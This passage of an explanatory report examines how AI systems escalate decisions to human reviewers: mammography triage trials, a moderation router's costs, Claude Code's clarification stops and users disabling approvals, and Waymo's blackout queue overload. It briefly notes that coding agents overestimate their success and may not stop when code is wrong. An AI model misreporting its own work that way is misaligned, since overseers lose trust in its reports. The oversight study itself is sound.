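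MASAI routed examinations by risk rather than uncertainty. Under its rule, an examination that the AI classifies as cancerous with high confidence goes to two radiologists. In the Dutch design, the AI would recall the woman without a radiologist reading the examination.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of routing, because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Radiologists saw the AI's marks and worked from separate lists for single and double reading, and only experienced radiologists received the single-reading lists. Removing a second reader should not by itself increase detection, so the higher detection probably came from the marks or from closer attention to high-risk cases. These gains could have hidden a drop in detection from single reading. Testing for such a drop would require a third group in which two radiologists read every examination with the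 AI's marks.

MASAI therefore supports the claim that the whole package can greatly reduce reading without a large increase in interval cancers. The claim that an AI's uncertainty can identify the examinations it should leave to radiologists is based instead on the Dutch and German simulations.

### Trials without a human reader

In all the prospective studies Gommers knew of in 2026, at least one radiologist read every examination. Verboom's team plans a prospective study of their approach in 84,000 women undergoing screening, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

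Dutch researchers are also discussing a randomised trial called PROTECTED-AI, in which the AI would dismiss examinations it considers normal and help radiologists read the rest. To protect the participants, radiologists outside the trial would still read the dismissed examinations, and their decisions would determine the women's care. The researchers could then count the cancers that the AI dismissed but these radiologists caught.

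## Human review queues in moderation, coding agents and driverless cars

Mammograms can wait until a radiologist is free, but delays can cause problems in other escalated cases. A harmful post may spread before a moderator sees it, a coding agent may sit idle until its user replies, and a driverless car may block a road while it waits for help.

### A router for moderation decisions

The content moderation company Zefr has tested a system that selects which of a language model's decisions a person should check (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Performance Predictors*). The model receives a post and a policy category, such as hate or violence. It replies 1 if the post belongs in the category, 0 if it doesn't, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the category's definition doesn't settle the case.

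A much simpler model, the router, then predicts whether that reply is right. It learns from three kinds of signal:

- the probabilities the language model gave to the possible replies, including the gap between the top two
- the confidence the language model states, from 0 to 100
- whether the reply was 2 or 3

Bachar and colleagues also tried having the language model reason before it answered. This made the model more confident but not better calibrated, so they left the reasoning out.

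They propose a different response to each inconclusive reply. If a video is too blurry to show what someone is drinking, the case goes to a senior reviewer, who may not be able to identify the drink either. If the video clearly shows alcohol-free beer and the policy doesn't mention it, the company can amend the policy, which settles every later case of the same kind.

The tests used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table shows how well the router and the best single probability signal separated right decisions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, for four of the nine language models.

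| Language model | Text, single signal | Text, router | Video, single signal | Video, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |

On text, the router helped most where the single signal was weakest. On video, it did worse than the single signal for three of these four models. However, each video test contained only 45 errors, so chance could explain much of the difference.

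For GPT-4o on text, the router sent 151 decisions to reviewers and the single signal sent 275, although both ranked decisions about equally well. Most of the reduction must therefore come from a stricter threshold, which a designer could also apply to the single signal.

### What the reviews cost

Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a missed error from the business lost when customers leave, and set the cost of a human review at about 64% of that. For GPT-4o mini on text, they report that the router cut the expected cost by 71% compared with the best single signal, from $132 to $38.

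The $38 can't be the full cost, because the 148 reviews the router requested come to about $80 on their own. Without any reviews, the 150 errors in the test set would cost $127, or about $0.85 each, so a review costs about $0.54. The published formula gives a lower total because it subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch, even though that cost was never added.

The table removes this double counting. The numbers of missed errors are estimates worked out from the published costs.

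| | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 47 | $219 |
| Router | 148 | 50 | $122 |

The router is still 44% cheaper than the single signal, but it saves almost nothing compared with having no reviewers. At these prices, reviews save more than they cost only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. About 68% of the decisions the router sent for review were wrong, compared with 31% for the single signal.

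The calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they got 10% of the escalated cases wrong, the router's total would rise to about $135, and the company would save money by not using reviewers.

That conclusion depends on counting only lost business. For a post that threatens violence, a review might cost 5% as much as an error. With the same decisions, the total cost would equal that of 150 errors without review, 64 with the single signal and 57 with the router. Human review would be worthwhile, but choosing the router over the single signal would make little difference, because both miss about the same number of errors.

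### When a coding agent stops to ask

The person who reviews a coding agent's work is usually its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

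Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask some unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

Complex tasks also have more steps. If an agent asked a question at a random 2% of steps, it would ask at least one in 18% of ten-step tasks and 55% of forty-step tasks. The number of questions can therefore more than double even if the agent cannot detect when it is likely to be wrong.

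The table gives the most common reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

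At many of these stops, the agent asks for something that only the user can supply, such as a preference or a password. Escalation is very valuable in those cases, and a larger model couldn't replace the user. But an agent that needs a password isn't necessarily uncertain about anything. The list also has no category for doubts about whether finished code works. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their success, so an agent may not stop when its code is wrong.

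Users' interruptions give some indication of what the agent failed to ask. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude Code might have received sooner if it had asked. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. To find out whether the agent stops at the right moments, researchers would need to compare its questions with the errors in its finished work.

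### Approvals and attention

By default, Claude Code also asks the user to approve each action, whether or not it is uncertain. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned these approval requests off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but if they also assign longer tasks, each turn gives them more time to interrupt.

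Users may also turn approvals off because of the kind of fatigue that *Oversight Has a Capacity* models. If they notice that they have stopped reading the requests, they may decide that the approvals are pointless. The data can't separate fatigue from justified trust, and don't show how carefully the remaining users read what they approve. Even radiologists made more mistakes when an AI's marks were misleading.

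Once a user turns approvals off, the agent's own questions matter more. If it doesn't ask, the user has to notice the problem unprompted.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

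Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the dark intersections without notable problems. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to its depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

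The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

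The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a later city hearing refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the area during those hours, so the figure appears to count stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco also concluded that some cars must have stopped more than once.

The effects were serious even with the lower count. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. City staff who tried to get cars moved faced a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called it 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

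Waymo didn't disclose the number of stops for almost six weeks, until 30 January. A company representative had declined to give the number at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

### One event, many questions

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the software and the staffing depend on each other, because a rule for when to ask for help is safe only if someone can answer in time.

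Companies usually plan their staffing around the average number of requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which is enough if cars rarely need help at the same time.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 copies of an AI system, and each copy has a 1 in 2,000 chance of asking for help in any given minute (these numbers are invented). The operator receives an average of 50 requests a minute. If the copies run into trouble independently, that number typically varies by only about seven in either direction, so a staff that can answer 100 requests a minute will almost never fall behind.

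Now suppose an event makes many copies uncertain at once and raises the chance of a request to 1 in 500. Requests arrive at 200 a minute, and the staff still answer 100. The queue grows by 100 every minute, so after half an hour 3,000 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 30 minutes. If the event then ends and requests return to 50 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog.

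| Minutes since the event began | New requests per minute | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 200, falling to 50 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 90 | 50 | 0 |

An attacker can flood a review queue deliberately, but a queue can also overload without an attacker. Because the copies run the same software, an unfamiliar situation that confuses one will probably confuse the others. A new kind of post could cause this overload in a moderation system, and a change to a popular programming tool could cause it with coding agents. Testing one copy at a time won't reveal the problem, because each copy behaves as intended.

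Stalled cars can also generate more requests by blocking other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith observes that some of the robotaxis were in each other's way, so the order in which staff dealt with them could matter. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could add to the delays caused by the staff shortage. If so, answering the car at the front of a jam first would help more than answering requests in the order they arrived.

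### Asking less often

As part of its remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. It has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in such requests, so it can respond sooner. At the city hearing, its representatives described more training for hotline staff and a way to deal with the most urgent problems first.

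When the review queue is long, it can be right to request fewer reviews, because delay raises c, the loss from a review in Chow's rule. Suppose a driverless car's expected loss from crossing an intersection without confirmation is 0.02. The car should request confirmation if a quick answer makes c equal to 0.01, but if waiting half an hour in traffic raises c to 0.05, it should cross without confirmation, provided the 0.02 estimate is accurate. A fixed confidence threshold can't adjust for the delay.

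Marking a region also makes better use of people, because one person can answer thousands of questions with the same cause by confirming that the power is out. However, a mistake would affect every car in the region.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood, quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, called on Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more people in emergencies. In the invented example, the operator would need to double its staff for an event that might happen once a year, or find people who could start within minutes.

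Designers can also make waiting less harmful. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle stops when it can't continue. A car waiting at the kerb is much less of an obstruction than one in a traffic lane. Similarly, a platform can limit how widely a post spreads until someone reviews it, and a coding agent can work on another part of its task until the user replies.

Asking less often is safe only if the cars are usually right without help. Crossing more than 7,000 dark signals is encouraging, but not every dark intersection is a simple four-way stop, and police directed traffic by hand at some of them during the blackout. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Officers also use hand signals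 during outages, as Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The recall doesn't show that fewer requests caused these failures, but a remote worker might have prevented errors of this kind.

### When the remote worker is wrong

A quick answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport safety investigators, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

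The worker, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question to a worker, but the worker's answer made the outcome worse. In the deferral rule's terms, escalation had negative value. Investigators had not yet established why the worker gave that answer, so the case isn't evidence of fatigue.

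Waymo says its remote workers give advice that a car can reject. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this safeguard. One case can't show how often the safeguard fails, but it does reveal a difficulty in the design. A car requests help because it is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer. A second opinion would help only if the second worker is unlikely to make the same mistake, and it would double the work when the queue is already long.

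Markey's office also asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to answer. Without those figures, regulators can't estimate how close a company's queue is to overload on an ordinary day. They would also need to know how often the remote workers' answers are wrong. A company could measure this by having a second person check a random sample of those answers against the cars' recordings.
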